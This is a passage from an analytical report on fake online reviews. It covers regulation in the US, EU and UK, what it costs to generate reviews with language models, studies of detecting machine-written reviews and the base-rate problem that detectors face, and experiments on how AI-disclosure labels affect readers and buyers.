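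This dispute matters for reviews, though the request does not mention them. Almost every review site puts the "most helpful" reviews on top or hides those its software flags as suspicious. If courts adopted the FTC's reading, a site could be liable for promoting a fake review even when it would not be liable for storing it. TechFreedom's president, Berin Szóka, predicts that liability for recommendations would put even the biggest platforms out of business. That might happen if platforms had to pay for every harmful post they ranked, but it is less likely if the law requires only reasonable precautions, as British law now does for reviews.

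### Hosts' duties in the EU and the UK

The European Union amended its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in 2019, and the changes have applied since May 28, 2022. The directive now bans submitting false consumer reviews or commissioning others to submit them. Businesses that give shoppers access to reviews, including review hosts, must tell readers whether and how they make sure that reviewers bought or used the product. They may not say that reviews come from buyers or users unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check.

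A site that hosts reviews in the EU may choose not to check them, as long as it says so. The required notice describes how the site checks reviews, whether or not software helped a customer with her wording. Shoppers can use it equally for fakes written by people and by software, because neither kind of invented reviewer has a purchase on record. But a site can comply by putting an unhelpful sentence on a page few people open.

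The duty did respond to a real gap. In January 2022, four months before it took effect, the European Commission published the results of a sweep of 223 websites by national consumer authorities. For 144 of them, almost two-thirds, the authorities could not confirm that the business was doing enough to make sure its reviews were genuine. The sweep provides a baseline but does not show what the duty has achieved.

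The United Kingdom goes further. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 6, 2025, defining them as reviews that falsely claim to be based on a person's genuine experience. The Act also prohibits publishing reviews without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, so a British host that checks nothing breaks the law even if it discloses that it does no checks.

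The Act also prohibits offering businesses services that facilitate fake reviews. A British company like Rytr could not rely on quite the same defense, although its lawyers would still argue that a drafting tool does not facilitate fraud merely because a customer could misuse it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, can itself decide that a company has broken it and impose a fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whereas the FTC has to persuade a court before it can collect a penalty.

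The CMA's best-known results on reviews came from investigations it opened under the previous law. In January 2025 Google promised to improve its detection of fake reviews, to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that use them, and to switch off new reviews for repeat offenders. In June 2025 Amazon made similar promises and also agreed to act against sellers who attach a new product to the reviews of an unrelated one. The FTC had pursued Bountiful over this practice but then left it out of the 2024 Rule. The marketplace therefore has to look for the practice in Britain, whereas the FTC has to find each seller itself in the United States. The CMA's first cases under the new Act, opened in November 2025, concerned online pricing.

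These promises show that large hosts can accept a duty to look for fakes and stay in business, but not how many fakes they still miss. Smaller hosts have less money and fewer signals for detecting fakes, which is presumably why both European laws require proportionate steps.

The United States could adopt the EU's approach more easily than Britain's. The EU's duty to describe how reviews are checked concerns the host's own statements, as Sitejabber's case did, so Section 230 is a smaller obstacle. A duty like Britain's to remove other people's fake reviews would come much closer to treating the host as their publisher, and Congress would probably have to change Section 230 first.

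### When the seller is abroad, anonymous or the victim

The sponsor model depends on the FTC being able to identify and reach the seller. The FTC Act covers foreign conduct that is reasonably likely to injure people in the United States, but the FTC can do little to a foreign seller who has no American assets and ignores its lawsuit. The marketplace can still close his account, hold his money and delete his reviews.

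The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to collect and verify the identity, bank account and contact details of high-volume sellers, defined as those who make at least 200 sales worth at least $5,000 in total within a year. These records give an investigator a name to start from. The Act does not cover reviewers, sites that publish reviews but sell nothing, or smaller sellers, and a seller can stay below the threshold by spreading sales over several accounts.

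Anonymous reviewers are hard to identify. Hadeed Carpet Cleaning, a Virginia company, sued over seven critical Yelp reviews that it could not match to its customer records, and asked Yelp for the reviewers' identities. A Virginia appeals court sided with Hadeed in 2014, but the state's highest court reversed the decision in 2015 because a Virginia court could not compel Yelp, which was based in California, to hand over the records. Years of litigation had not established whether the seven reviewers were customers. Courts have reason to be careful with such requests, because anonymity also protects honest critics from businesses that might want to intimidate them.

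Fake reviews that attack a competitor fit the sponsor model worst. The 2009 Guides concern people who vouch for a product, and the 2024 Rule covers attacks only through a combination of provisions. Suppose a restaurant owner pays an agency for fifty fake one-star reviews of a competing restaurant. The agency violates the ban on creating and selling fake reviews. The owner violates the ban on paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment, which the FTC applied to negative reviews as well as positive ones. The ban on buying fake reviews doesn't apply to him because it covers only reviews of the buyer's own business. If he has a language model write the reviews for free, he violates the ban on writing fake reviews.

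The law thus covers the person behind a fake review in every case, but someone has to find him. When the review is fake praise, the owner of the promoted product is a suspect. Fifty complaints about a restaurant could come from any of its competitors, a dismissed cook, an extortionist or fifty unhappy diners. An "AI-generated" label would not separate these possibilities, because the diners might have used AI too. A record of who had booked a table would help more, but usually only the restaurant or the booking service has it. In the United States, the host has no duty to check reviews, so the victim has to persuade it to act. In Britain, the host must have a reasonable process for preventing and removing fakes.

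Stricter duties on hosts also give businesses a new way to harm their rivals. If a host puts a public warning on any business whose page fills with fake praise, a competitor can trigger the warning by buying fake five-star reviews for that business. A host that penalizes businesses for fake reviews therefore needs evidence that the business arranged them, and the text of a machine-written review will rarely contain any.

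## How many reviews are machine-written and who can tell

Fake reviews were cheap before software could write them. Walsh's *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes how the British consumer group Which? set up a fictitious company, Gold Lion Labs, and bought positive reviews for it from a broker. Prices started at £4 a review, roughly $5. The broker claimed to have produced nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers, or about 28 each. The investigation predates Britain's ban on fake reviews, so the price may have changed.

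### What it costs to write one

Model developers charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The average Trustpilot review in 2023 and 2024 ran to 33 words, or about 45 tokens. Suppose a seller also gives the model 500 tokens of product details and instructions about tone. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, the company's low-cost GPT-6 Luna model costs $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output. The cost of one review is then:

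- instructions: 500 × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00005
- review: 45 × $0.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0000225

A thousand reviews written by Luna cost about seven cents, and the broker's price for one review would pay for about 69,000 of them. If the model also produced 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each review, which developers bill as output, a thousand reviews would still cost less than 60 cents. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, costs 20 times as much as Luna (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*), so a thousand of its reviews would cost about $1.45 without the reasoning.

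The comparison exaggerates how much cheaper fraud has become, because the broker's £4 paid for the writing, an account that looked like a customer's, and someone to post the review from it. A language model eliminates only the cost of the writing.

Generating a review was already nearly free in March 2023, when OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A review of about 500 tokens would have cost about a tenth of a cent, so few sellers were probably holding off because of the price.

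### Trustpilot reviews after new models appeared

It is harder to establish how many sellers use language models this way, because a review doesn't show what wrote it. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examines whether reviews on Trustpilot changed just after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices, which avoids having to classify any text.

The researchers used 13.8 million reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024. About 60 percent were verified reviews, which Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed purchase or experience. Verified reviews are hard to fake in bulk, so they expected new models to affect mainly the unverified ones. They found four dates with price cuts, four with new models and two with both. They compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after, which left about 2.8 million reviews of 72,298 companies.

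Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect = (change in unverified reviews) − (change in verified reviews)

Anything else that affected all reviews that week, such as a holiday sale, should change both groups and cancel out. The researchers also adjusted for differences between companies and between calendar weeks. The two groups' ratings had moved in parallel before the events, which makes the comparison more credible.

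| Outcome | Average before the events | Change in unverified reviews relative to verified ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.76 stars | −0.017 stars |
| Share of one-star reviews | 26.4 percent | +0.34 percentage points |
| Share of five-star reviews | 62.8 percent | −0.46 percentage points |

Verified reviews barely changed. The shift in unverified reviews was small, and it was strongest three to five days after the events before fading. If the one-star figure applied equally to the roughly 560,000 unverified reviews posted in the ten weeks after the events, it would amount to about 1,900 extra one-star reviews. This estimate is crude because the study gives each company's day equal weight, regardless of how many reviews were posted.

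The effect came from new models. Price cuts alone had no clear effect on ratings, which fits the cost calculation above. After the four releases without a price cut, companies were also more likely to receive 20 to 99 unverified reviews in one day. Among companies with at least 50 reviews, ratings moved most for those with the fewest and the most.

The AI-written reviews leaned negative, which was surprising because most fake reviews that hosts report are praise, and a seller who can generate text for free might be expected to praise himself. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. Fake complaints are harder to trace to whoever ordered them, and convincing ones need specific details, which better models supply more easily. The researchers acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may instead remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints.

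The evidence for attacks is only suggestive. The study found no reliable rise in the total number of reviews. Its basic estimate of the change in one-star reviews was slightly negative, although the researchers discount it because the two groups' review counts were already moving differently before the events. The researchers also expected unverified reviews to become more alike if machines were writing more of them, but they did not. Honest but angry customers might also be more likely to post complaints when a better model can help write them. That would shift ratings in the same direction as attacks would, though it doesn't explain the short bursts as well.

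The researchers describe their estimate as a lower bound. Their method detects only changes, so it would show no effect if AI wrote 10 percent of unverified reviews both in the week before a release and in the week after. It also misses reviews that Trustpilot had already removed, and fake praise and fake complaints can cancel out in the average rating. For the same reasons, the study can't measure what share of reviews AI writes. If a change in Trustpilot's filtering caused some of the shift, the lower bound would be too high. The researchers consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

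### What review hosts count

The only large counts come from the review hosts themselves.

Amazon said it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, but for 2025 it said only "hundreds of millions". TechInformed reported that Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, which the Italian news agency 9colonne put at 7.4 percent of the reviews posted there that year. Tripadvisor reports every two years, so its latest figures are also for 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025). The latest figures from Google and Yelp are for 2025, and Google's appear in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026).

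| Host and year | Reviews blocked or removed | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | More than 275 million | Suspected fakes that never appeared in the store |
| Google Maps, 2025 | More than 292 million | Reviews that broke any policy, whether or not they were fake |
| Trustpilot, 2024 | 4.5 million | Fakes, 90 percent of them removed automatically |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 2.7 million | Reviews the company considered fraudulent, out of 31.1 million submitted |
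| Yelp, 2025 | About 2.4 million | Reviews removed by staff or because an account was closed, out of about 22 million |

These figures can't be added together or used to rank the hosts. Google's figure includes genuine reviews that broke other rules, and Yelp's leaves out the 17 percent of reviews that its software did not recommend. A rising total can mean more fakes or better filters. Trustpilot's automatic removals, for example, rose by 53 percent in 2024, and the company attributed the increase to its enhanced systems.

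Two of the hosts published separate counts of AI-written reviews. Yelp said its software had filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, or about 2.3 percent of those contributed. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 in 2024, about 0.7 percent. Both figures leave out AI-written reviews that the software missed and include human-written ones that it flagged by mistake. Neither company published an error rate.

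Some of the 714,000 removed reviews probably came from real customers who wanted help with their writing, so the removal figures are not counts of fake reviews. Yelp prohibits customers from writing reviews with outside AI tools, even when the experience is real. Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety explained the removals partly as a way to avoid a "sea of sameness", which is a complaint about style.

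A 2023 British government study estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, and that most of the fakes were positive. The estimate, cited in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), includes fakes written by people.

### Fifty reviews and 288 readers

Meng and colleagues also tested whether people can recognize a machine-written review. They took 25 genuine reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 others from product information. They told the model to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes for every ten reviews. They asked 288 British adults to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and mark each review as real or fake.

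The participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognized 65.8 percent of the genuine reviews but only 35.8 percent of the machine-written ones, because they tended to mark reviews as real. Their average confidence was about 67 on the study's scale, and the more confident participants were no more accurate. Accuracy rose only slightly over the first 35 reviews and then leveled off at around 51.5 percent.

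In a second study, the researchers gave the same reviews to seven leading language models from early 2025, three times each. The models' accuracy ranged from 35.6 to 50 percent. Together they caught only 9 percent of the machine-written reviews. Grok-3 labeled every review real, which gave it 50 percent accuracy because half of the reviews were real. The o1 model, which had written the fakes, recognized about 1 percent of them.

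In the third study, the human judges were suspicious of praise, so they caught more of the highly rated fakes but also rejected more of the highly rated genuine reviews. The language models were more likely to accept long reviews as genuine, which made them better at recognizing genuine reviews and worse at catching fakes. If people mainly distrust praise, a fake complaint is more likely to get past them, which gives an attacker another reason to write one.

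The experiment was small. It used 50 reviews from one product category, and a single model wrote all the fakes. Newer models might be better at spotting fakes, but they can also be used to write them. Still, the result shows that shoppers cannot be expected to recognize machine-written text by reading it, at least when the prompt was written with some care.

### Software trained to detect AI text

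The seven models in that study were general assistants, not trained to detect fakes. Trained detectors can do better. Meng and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people struggled with machine-written reviews but a model trained for the task performed well. They also cite research suggesting that detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. A host never knows the model, because fakers don't disclose it and can switch to a new one at any time.

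Lerman and colleagues reviewed the detection research published up to 2026 and called the results mixed. Some researchers found that AI-written reviews were more readable but less specific and less emotional than human ones. Others found that both people and advanced models had trouble telling the two apart. Detectors that combine the text with other signals, such as unusual patterns in a product's ratings, did somewhat better. Many studies tested detectors on fakes the researchers had generated themselves, so a high score may not carry over to a real site.

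In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the tool to classify academic writing, and that independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. The order forbids the company to make claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence. A host that advertised its reviews as "checked for AI" would need similar evidence from tests on reviews, not only on student essays.

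### The base-rate problem

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how common fakes are, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a host receives a million reviews and has an impressive detector that catches 95 percent of the fakes made with AI and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. The table shows the results when AI-made fakes are 5 percent of all reviews and when they are 0.5 percent.

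| | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made fakes among the million | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Fakes caught | 47,500 | 4,750 |
| Fakes missed | 2,500 | 250 |
| Other reviews wrongly flagged | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| All flags | 57,000 | 14,700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83 percent | 32 percent |

If 0.5 percent of reviews are AI-made fakes, two of every three reviews the detector flags are not fakes, even though the detector works as well as before. There are 90 percent fewer fakes, but the number of wrongly flagged reviews hardly changes because almost all reviews are still not AI-made fakes.

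If p is the share of AI-made fakes, the share of flags that are right is:

0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p))

More than half of the detector's flags are correct once machine-written reviews make up just over 1 percent of the total. If they make up only 0.5 percent, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about one human-written review in 4,000 for 95 percent of its flags to be correct.

Suppose a host had used Workado's detector, 5 percent of the reviews were AI-made fakes, and the detector was wrong equally often about fakes and other reviews. At the advertised 98 percent accuracy, 72 percent of the reviews it flagged would be fakes. At 53 percent accuracy, fewer than 6 percent would be, so the host would do almost as well by picking reviews at random.

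All of these figures favor the detector, because they assume that it mistakes few honest reviews for fakes. A detector of AI text can't tell a fake review written with AI from a real customer's review polished with AI. Suppose fakes made with AI are 5 percent of the million reviews and honest reviews polished with AI are another 10 percent. If the detector catches 95 percent of all AI text and still wrongly flags 1 percent of human text, it flags 47,500 fakes, 95,000 honest reviews polished with AI and 8,500 reviews written by people. Only 31 percent of the flagged reviews are then AI-made fakes. This share falls further as more customers use AI for their reviews, even if the detector gets no worse.

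The harm from a mistaken flag therefore depends on what the host does with it. If a flag only sends the review to a person who checks the account, 9,500 mistakes in a million reviews are manageable. If the host deletes the review or publicly labels it "AI-generated", each mistake harms a customer, who may not know how to appeal.

### Signals that do not depend on the wording

Sites that host reviews rely heavily on evidence other than a review's wording. Amazon says its models look at connections between accounts, sign-in activity and review history, among thousands of data points. Yelp put 363 alerts on business pages in 2025 after finding many suspicious positive reviews from a single internet address, or reviews by people who might belong to a group that trades in reviews. This kind of evidence works equally well against fakes written by people and by software.

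The Which? investigation found plenty of evidence against suspicious reviewers on Facebook. The 19 profiles that praised Gold Lion Labs had also reviewed 168 other businesses in common. One had reviewed a mobile mechanic in London, a wheel repair service in Texas and a removal company in Canada, and all 19 had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. Despite this evidence, Facebook initially removed only 18 of the 29 profiles that Which? first reported, and it took more than a month to remove the rest.

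Evidence from a reviewer's account is weakest when the account has no history. Walsh found a business with a 4.9-star score on Trustpilot, even though the site had already posted an alert about the business's misleading behavior. First-time reviewers had left 91 percent of its five-star ratings. That pattern is suspicious, but any one of those reviewers looks the same as an honest customer who joined to write a single review. Fake reviewers can also hide their IP addresses, as Sunday Riley's staff did.

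Hosts also watch for bursts of reviews. When Google sees a spike in spam on a business's page, it removes the fakes, pauses new reviews and shows a notice explaining the pause. The Trustpilot study suggests that bursts may be useful evidence of AI-written reviews. But many bursts are innocent. In the study's sample, nearly 39 percent of all reviews came on days when a company received at least 20 reviews of one kind, verified or unverified, and most of these were verified. Fakers can also avoid bursts by spreading their reviews over several weeks. The broker that Which? hired added 11 reviews to Facebook in one day but took three weeks to add 19 to Trustpilot.

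Real people can also produce bursts of fake reviews. In 2025 Yelp removed more than 63,100 reviews from business pages that had drawn attention through viral social media posts. People who pile onto a restaurant because of a video have usually never eaten there, but they write their own complaints, so an AI-text detector would not flag their reviews. Pausing reviews also blocks real customers from posting, and a competitor could trigger a pause on purpose, just as it could trigger a public warning.

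Payment records are the most direct evidence that someone bought a review, but review sites seldom have them because the buyer and the broker usually make their deal elsewhere. Yelp's investigators infiltrate groups on other sites where people trade reviews. In 2025 they made over 1,020 reports to those sites, 60 percent of which led to the removal of content. Yelp put alerts about paid reviews on only 128 business pages that year. The FTC, unlike Yelp, can compel a company to hand over its records.

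### What a verified purchase proves

A record of the purchase is the best evidence that a review is real, and better language models don't weaken that evidence. Meng and colleagues concluded that review systems are open to mechanized fraud unless they rely on trustworthy purchase verification, and noted that watermarks do not yet work on texts as short as reviews.

Verification also raises the cost of a fake review again. Suppose a seller privately refunds someone for buying his $30 blender on a marketplace and writing a five-star review. If the marketplace takes a 15 percent commission, he loses $4.50 on the sale, plus shipping, and the blender itself if the reviewer keeps it. The commission alone is about what a broker charged for a review in the Which? investigation, and roughly 60,000 times the cost of generating the text.

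A verified badge shows that a sale took place, but not whether the buyer was paid for her opinion or used the product. TruHeight allegedly offered real buyers free or discounted products in return for five-star reviews, which a purchase check alone would not have exposed. Sitejabber's early ratings came from real purchasers who had not yet received what they bought.

Sellers can also influence which customers leave verified reviews. Before the OpenAI events, unverified Trustpilot reviews were about one star lower than verified reviews of the same companies. Lerman and colleagues suggest that unhappy customers may prefer to stay anonymous, and that companies may encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews. Fake complaints could also explain part of the gap. A shopper who reads only verified reviews avoids most reviews from invented customers but may get an overly positive impression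 of the company.

Requiring verification for every review would exclude many genuine ones. Someone who pays cash at a restaurant, receives a blender as a gift or gives up after waiting two hours at a clinic may have no record that a host can check. About 40 percent of the reviews in the Trustpilot study were unverified, and nobody knows how many of those were genuine. A host can show which reviews it has verified and explain how, so readers can decide how much weight to give the others.

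### Millions of removals and a handful of cases

Amazon blocked an average of nearly nine reviews per second in 2024. In the two years since its rule on fake reviews took effect, the FTC has sent ten warning letters and brought only a handful of cases. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one case can cover several thousand reviews, as TruHeight's did, and a host can block a review on suspicion while the FTC has to prove a violation. But the difference is so large that hosts clearly do nearly all the work of keeping fake reviews from readers.

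When a host blocks a fake review, the seller who ordered it loses only what he spent on it. That used to be $5. If he generates the text himself, it is a fraction of a cent plus whatever the account cost him, and he can try again with different wording. Hosts can make this more expensive by closing accounts, and they close many. Google restricted more than 782,000 accounts on Maps in 2025. Yelp closed over 1.3 million, but most of these belonged to airline phone-support scams, and only about 2,000 were closed for review exchange rings or similar activity.

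Cases affect the seller more directly, because they can cost him money and bind him for years. They depend on both the accounts and timing that a host sees and the emails and payments that an investigator can obtain. Hosts have reasons to withhold some of what they know, as the Hadeed litigation showed. Yelp said it had avoided producing personal information for 99 percent of the accounts that law enforcement, government agencies and private parties asked about in 2025.

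## What labels do to readers

Even a correctly applied label is useless if readers overlook it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. The FTC had evidence of both problems before it revised the Guides in 2009. It had commissioned two studies of notices such as "results not typical", the disclaimer that had protected advertisers since 1980.

### How readers took "results not typical"

Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis carried out both studies in shopping malls. The earlier one, *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (2003), recruited 200 people who took dietary supplements and had breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain. Four in five were 60 or older. One group read only a letter praising a supplement. The others also read a booklet of 18 testimonials, with either no disclaimer or one of four disclaimers in a box at the bottom of each page. The bluntest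 disclaimer warned that the testimonials "do not prove our product works" and that readers should not expect similar results.

Without a disclaimer, 71 to 79 percent of readers, depending on the ailment, thought the supplement would help at least half of the people who tried it. With the bluntest disclaimer, 68 to 74 percent still thought so. None of the four disclaimers made a statistically significant difference.

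Part of the problem was that people missed the disclaimers. Only one of the 132 people who had seen a disclaimer mentioned it when interviewers asked what the booklet was about. When interviewers asked about disclaimers directly, between 27 and 48 percent correctly recalled the point. But noticing a disclaimer did not help much, because the longest one, which the most people remembered, worked no better than the others.

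The other, larger study, *Effects of Consumer Testimonials* (Hastak and Mazis, 2004), reported on 1,624 interviews in 12 cities about ads for three fictitious products: a weight-loss program called WeightGuard, a cholesterol-lowering supplement, and a vending machine business. The interviewees were people who might plausibly buy each product, such as recent dieters for WeightGuard. The WeightGuard ads had five testimonials, and the notices were in bold red type. The table shows the share of readers who said the ad suggested that new users could expect to lose at least as much as the least successful person in it, who lost 24 pounds in one ad and 48 in the other.

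| Notice in the ad | Testimonials of 24 to 36 pounds | Testimonials of 48 to 72 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 percent | 69 percent |
| "Results not typical" | 75 percent | 55 percent |
| A warning that a few people's experiences were not a likely result | 76 percent | 48 percent |
| "The average WeightGuard user loses about 10 pounds in three months" | 38 percent | 15 percent |

The two warnings helped somewhat with the more extravagant claims, though about half of the readers still believed the ad's claim. They did not help with the smaller claims. In the cholesterol and vending machine ads, "results not typical" had no significant effect on what readers thought the ad promised.

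The notice with the average figure did much better, but 42 percent of readers of the ad with smaller claims still said that new users could expect to lose 20 pounds or more, at least twice the average printed in red. The FTC can treat an ad as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of consumers, so such an ad could still be deceptive. The agency conceded that such notices had flaws but thought they would still be more useful than what it called "ritualistic" disclaimers.

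### What the industry said about the tests

Trade groups argued that two studies of print ads could not justify a policy for every medium. They also argued that the ads had not deceived many respondents, who took them to mean that the results were typical but did not believe it.

The data suggest that readers discount advertising even without a disclaimer. Among people who read a single testimonial about earning $2,400 a month from vending machines, 78 percent said the ad suggested that new owners could expect at least that much, but only 29 percent expected it themselves. When the ad included the disclaimer "Results not typical," 18 percent expected it, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about 65 people. Two-thirds of those who saw the smaller weight-loss claims expected new users to lose at least 20 pounds on average, with or without the disclaimer.

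The law firm Kelley Drye submitted a telephone survey in which most people expected their own results to differ from a testimonial's. The FTC replied that the survey had not shown anyone an ad or checked whether respondents wanted to lose weight or make money this way. Even so, 31 percent of those asked about weight-loss programs expected to do at least as well as the person in the testimonial. The case for bigger disclaimers instead of a new policy was weaker, because the disclaimers in the mall studies were already more prominent than those in ordinary ads.

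Hastak and Mazis acknowledged that the 2003 study had only about 35 people in each group, most of them elderly, and covered one product. The 2004 study found similar results with younger people and other products, which addresses much of that concern.

### Telling buyers what to expect

The FTC gave advertisers some latitude in working out the figure for generally expected results that replaced the disclaimer. They do not need an exact average of all their customers. They can rely on a sound clinical study of people like those in the ad, or on accepted science, such as the rule of thumb that losing a pound takes a deficit of 3,500 calories. The notice should identify the group behind the figure, for example men at least 30 pounds overweight in an eight-week study.

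Commenters objected that new companies would have no such data. The FTC answered that a new company would also need evidence to make the same claim in its own words, so it should not be able to avoid that requirement by quoting a customer. A company without figures could still use general praise. The 2004 study supports this advice. When the WeightGuard testimonials gave no numbers, only 16 of 64 readers thought the ad suggested anything about how many pounds new users would lose.

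Neither mall study tested notices of payment. The FTC instead relied on an argument one of its officials had made in a 2006 letter, that readers may give a sponsored consumer's praise more weight because they assume she is independent of the marketer. The reasoning is sound, and a notice of payment gives readers the fact they lack, but it works only on readers who see it. In the 2003 study, more than half of each group could not recall the point of a boxed notice printed in bold type on every page, and "#ad" at the end of a post is much easier to miss.

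### Reviews that readers think ChatGPT wrote

The best evidence on AI labels for reviews comes from three experiments by Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*. In the first, 292 people each rated two reviews from a set of 25 Yelp reviews or ChatGPT's rewrites of them. The researchers told some readers that the customer had written the review and others that ChatGPT had, whichever was true.

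Readers who thought a customer had written the review rated ChatGPT's rewrites about as highly as the originals. Describing a rewrite correctly as "written by ChatGPT" lowered its rating on a seven-point scale by 1.8 points for authenticity and 0.6 for helpfulness. The same description, applied falsely to an original review, lowered its ratings by 2.5 and 1.3 points. The description therefore did the most harm to customers who had written every word themselves, and a host makes the same mistake when its detector flags a human review.

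The rewrites kept the substance of the customers' accounts, much as an honest buyer would when using a writing tool. The description was accurate, but it probably led readers to doubt experiences the customers really had.

A second experiment, with 587 people, used only human-written reviews and varied what readers were told about them. The table shows the change in average rating compared with a review described simply as the customer's own.

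| What the researchers told readers | Authenticity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | −1.35 | −0.84 |
| Written by the customer and edited by ChatGPT | −0.71 | −0.64 |
| Written by ChatGPT, based on a verified in-person experience | −0.30 | +0.07 |
| Written by the customer, edited by ChatGPT, based on a verified in-person experience | −0.26 | −0.13 |

Once readers learned that someone had verified the visit, the remaining penalty was too small to distinguish from chance. Knight and colleagues conclude that readers mainly penalize AI because they suspect that nobody had the experience. That is probably right, but the main results leave out readers who were told of the verification and did not believe it. The researchers had announced this exclusion in advance. It removed about 86 of the 1,174 ratings, and with them the people most likely to mark a review down, so the real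 effect of a verified badge is probably somewhat weaker than the table suggests.

The same pattern appears on real sites, where reviews carry no AI label and readers have to guess. Knight and colleagues ran reviews of 3,082 San Francisco restaurants through an AI detector and found that Yelp users gave fewer "useful" votes to the reviews it flagged. When the researchers followed individual reviewers from before ChatGPT's release to after it, the drop in votes appeared only among those without Yelp's "Elite" badge, which Yelp staff award for the quantity and quality of a person's reviews. The badge itself might explain the difference, or Elite reviewers might use AI better.

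### The cost to honest users

In the figures for edited reviews, a customer who discloses that she used AI to tidy her sentences loses more than half a point for helpfulness and gains nothing. If she doesn't disclose it, readers will seldom notice. Sellers who invent customers are unlikely to label the fake reviews, so voluntary labels would mostly lower the standing of people honest enough to use them.

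Research on subjects other than reviews has found similar effects. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" for messages that AI had only helped write, as well as for those it had written entirely. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among people who already suspected it.

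Who makes the disclosure may also matter. Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* describes research in which consumers reacted less badly when a business disclosed that it used AI to answer reviews than when the review site added a tag. Readers may see a label added by the host as an accusation.

### Clicks, pledges and car sales

Participants risk nothing when they rate something in an experiment, so how people spend their own time and money is better evidence of what labels do. Labels have had large effects on those choices.

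Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared ads by human experts with ads that AI had modified or made from scratch. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the fully AI-made ads drew up to 19 percent more clicks than the experts' ads, but that disclosing the use of AI cut the click-through rate by 31.5 percent. The drop came from a field test, according to The Decoder. If it is relative to the unlabeled AI ad, then for every 100 clicks on an expert's ad, an AI-made ad would draw up to 119 without a label and about 82 with one.

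Other evidence suggests that the loss is not inevitable. The research firm MediaScience tested four formats of AI label on video ads with 900 Americans, and TV Tech's *Study* reports that the labels did not hurt the ads' performance. But people in a test have agreed to watch, while people scrolling through a website can ignore an ad, so I expect a field test would detect losses that a panel misses.

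*AI in disguise* examined ads that carried no label. In data covering more than 16 billion impressions, AI-made images drew more clicks than human-made ones only if they did not look like AI.

Kickstarter, a site where the public funds creative projects, requires creators to disclose their use of AI. *How to Disclose?* (2026) used this requirement as a natural experiment and found that disclosure cut the money projects raised by 39.8 percent and the number of backers by 23.9 percent. Follow-up experiments suggested that explicit and authentic wording reduced the loss.

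The largest experiment on reviews, *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, tested review summaries on an Asian website that sells cars for an average of about $62,000. Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly divided 152,634 users into seven groups of roughly 22,000. Three groups saw summaries of a car's strengths and weaknesses that differed only in their labels.

| Label on the balanced summary | Dealer appointments | Purchases |
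|---|---|---|
| None | 1,752 | 70 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,709 | 97 |
| "AI-Generated" | 2,164 | 38 |

The AI label increased appointments but roughly halved purchases. When the summaries listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 with it, 85 without).

The researchers think shoppers believed the AI had processed a great many reviews, and so found the strengths worth a visit and the weaknesses too worrying to accept at that price. If so, an "AI-generated" label can raise the credibility of a summary while lowering that of a single review. That is plausible, because AI can read many reviews but cannot be a customer. But greater credibility helps shoppers only if the summary is accurate. *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (Holtz, 2026) discusses a separate study of 905 Tripadvisor hotels in which AI summaries were more positive than the reviews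 they summarized.

Holtz, who commented on the car experiment at an FTC conference, doubted that its "paradox" was a general effect, because it rests on a couple of the seven groups and a study with so many comparisons will produce some striking results by chance. The gap between 38 and 70 purchases is probably too wide to be due to chance alone, but the numbers are small and come from one website.

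The Interactive Advertising Bureau cites the fall in clicks in guidelines that reserve labels for AI use that could mislead consumers, and it warns of "label fatigue" if advertisers overuse them, according to MediaPost. The trade group has an interest in fewer labels, but its distinction is reasonable and resembles the FTC's test for omissions, which requires a false belief that matters to buyers. Lost clicks, pledges and sales are good evidence that AI use matters to buyers, but they are not evidence that buyers believed anything false before they saw the label.

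### Arguments hold up better than testimony

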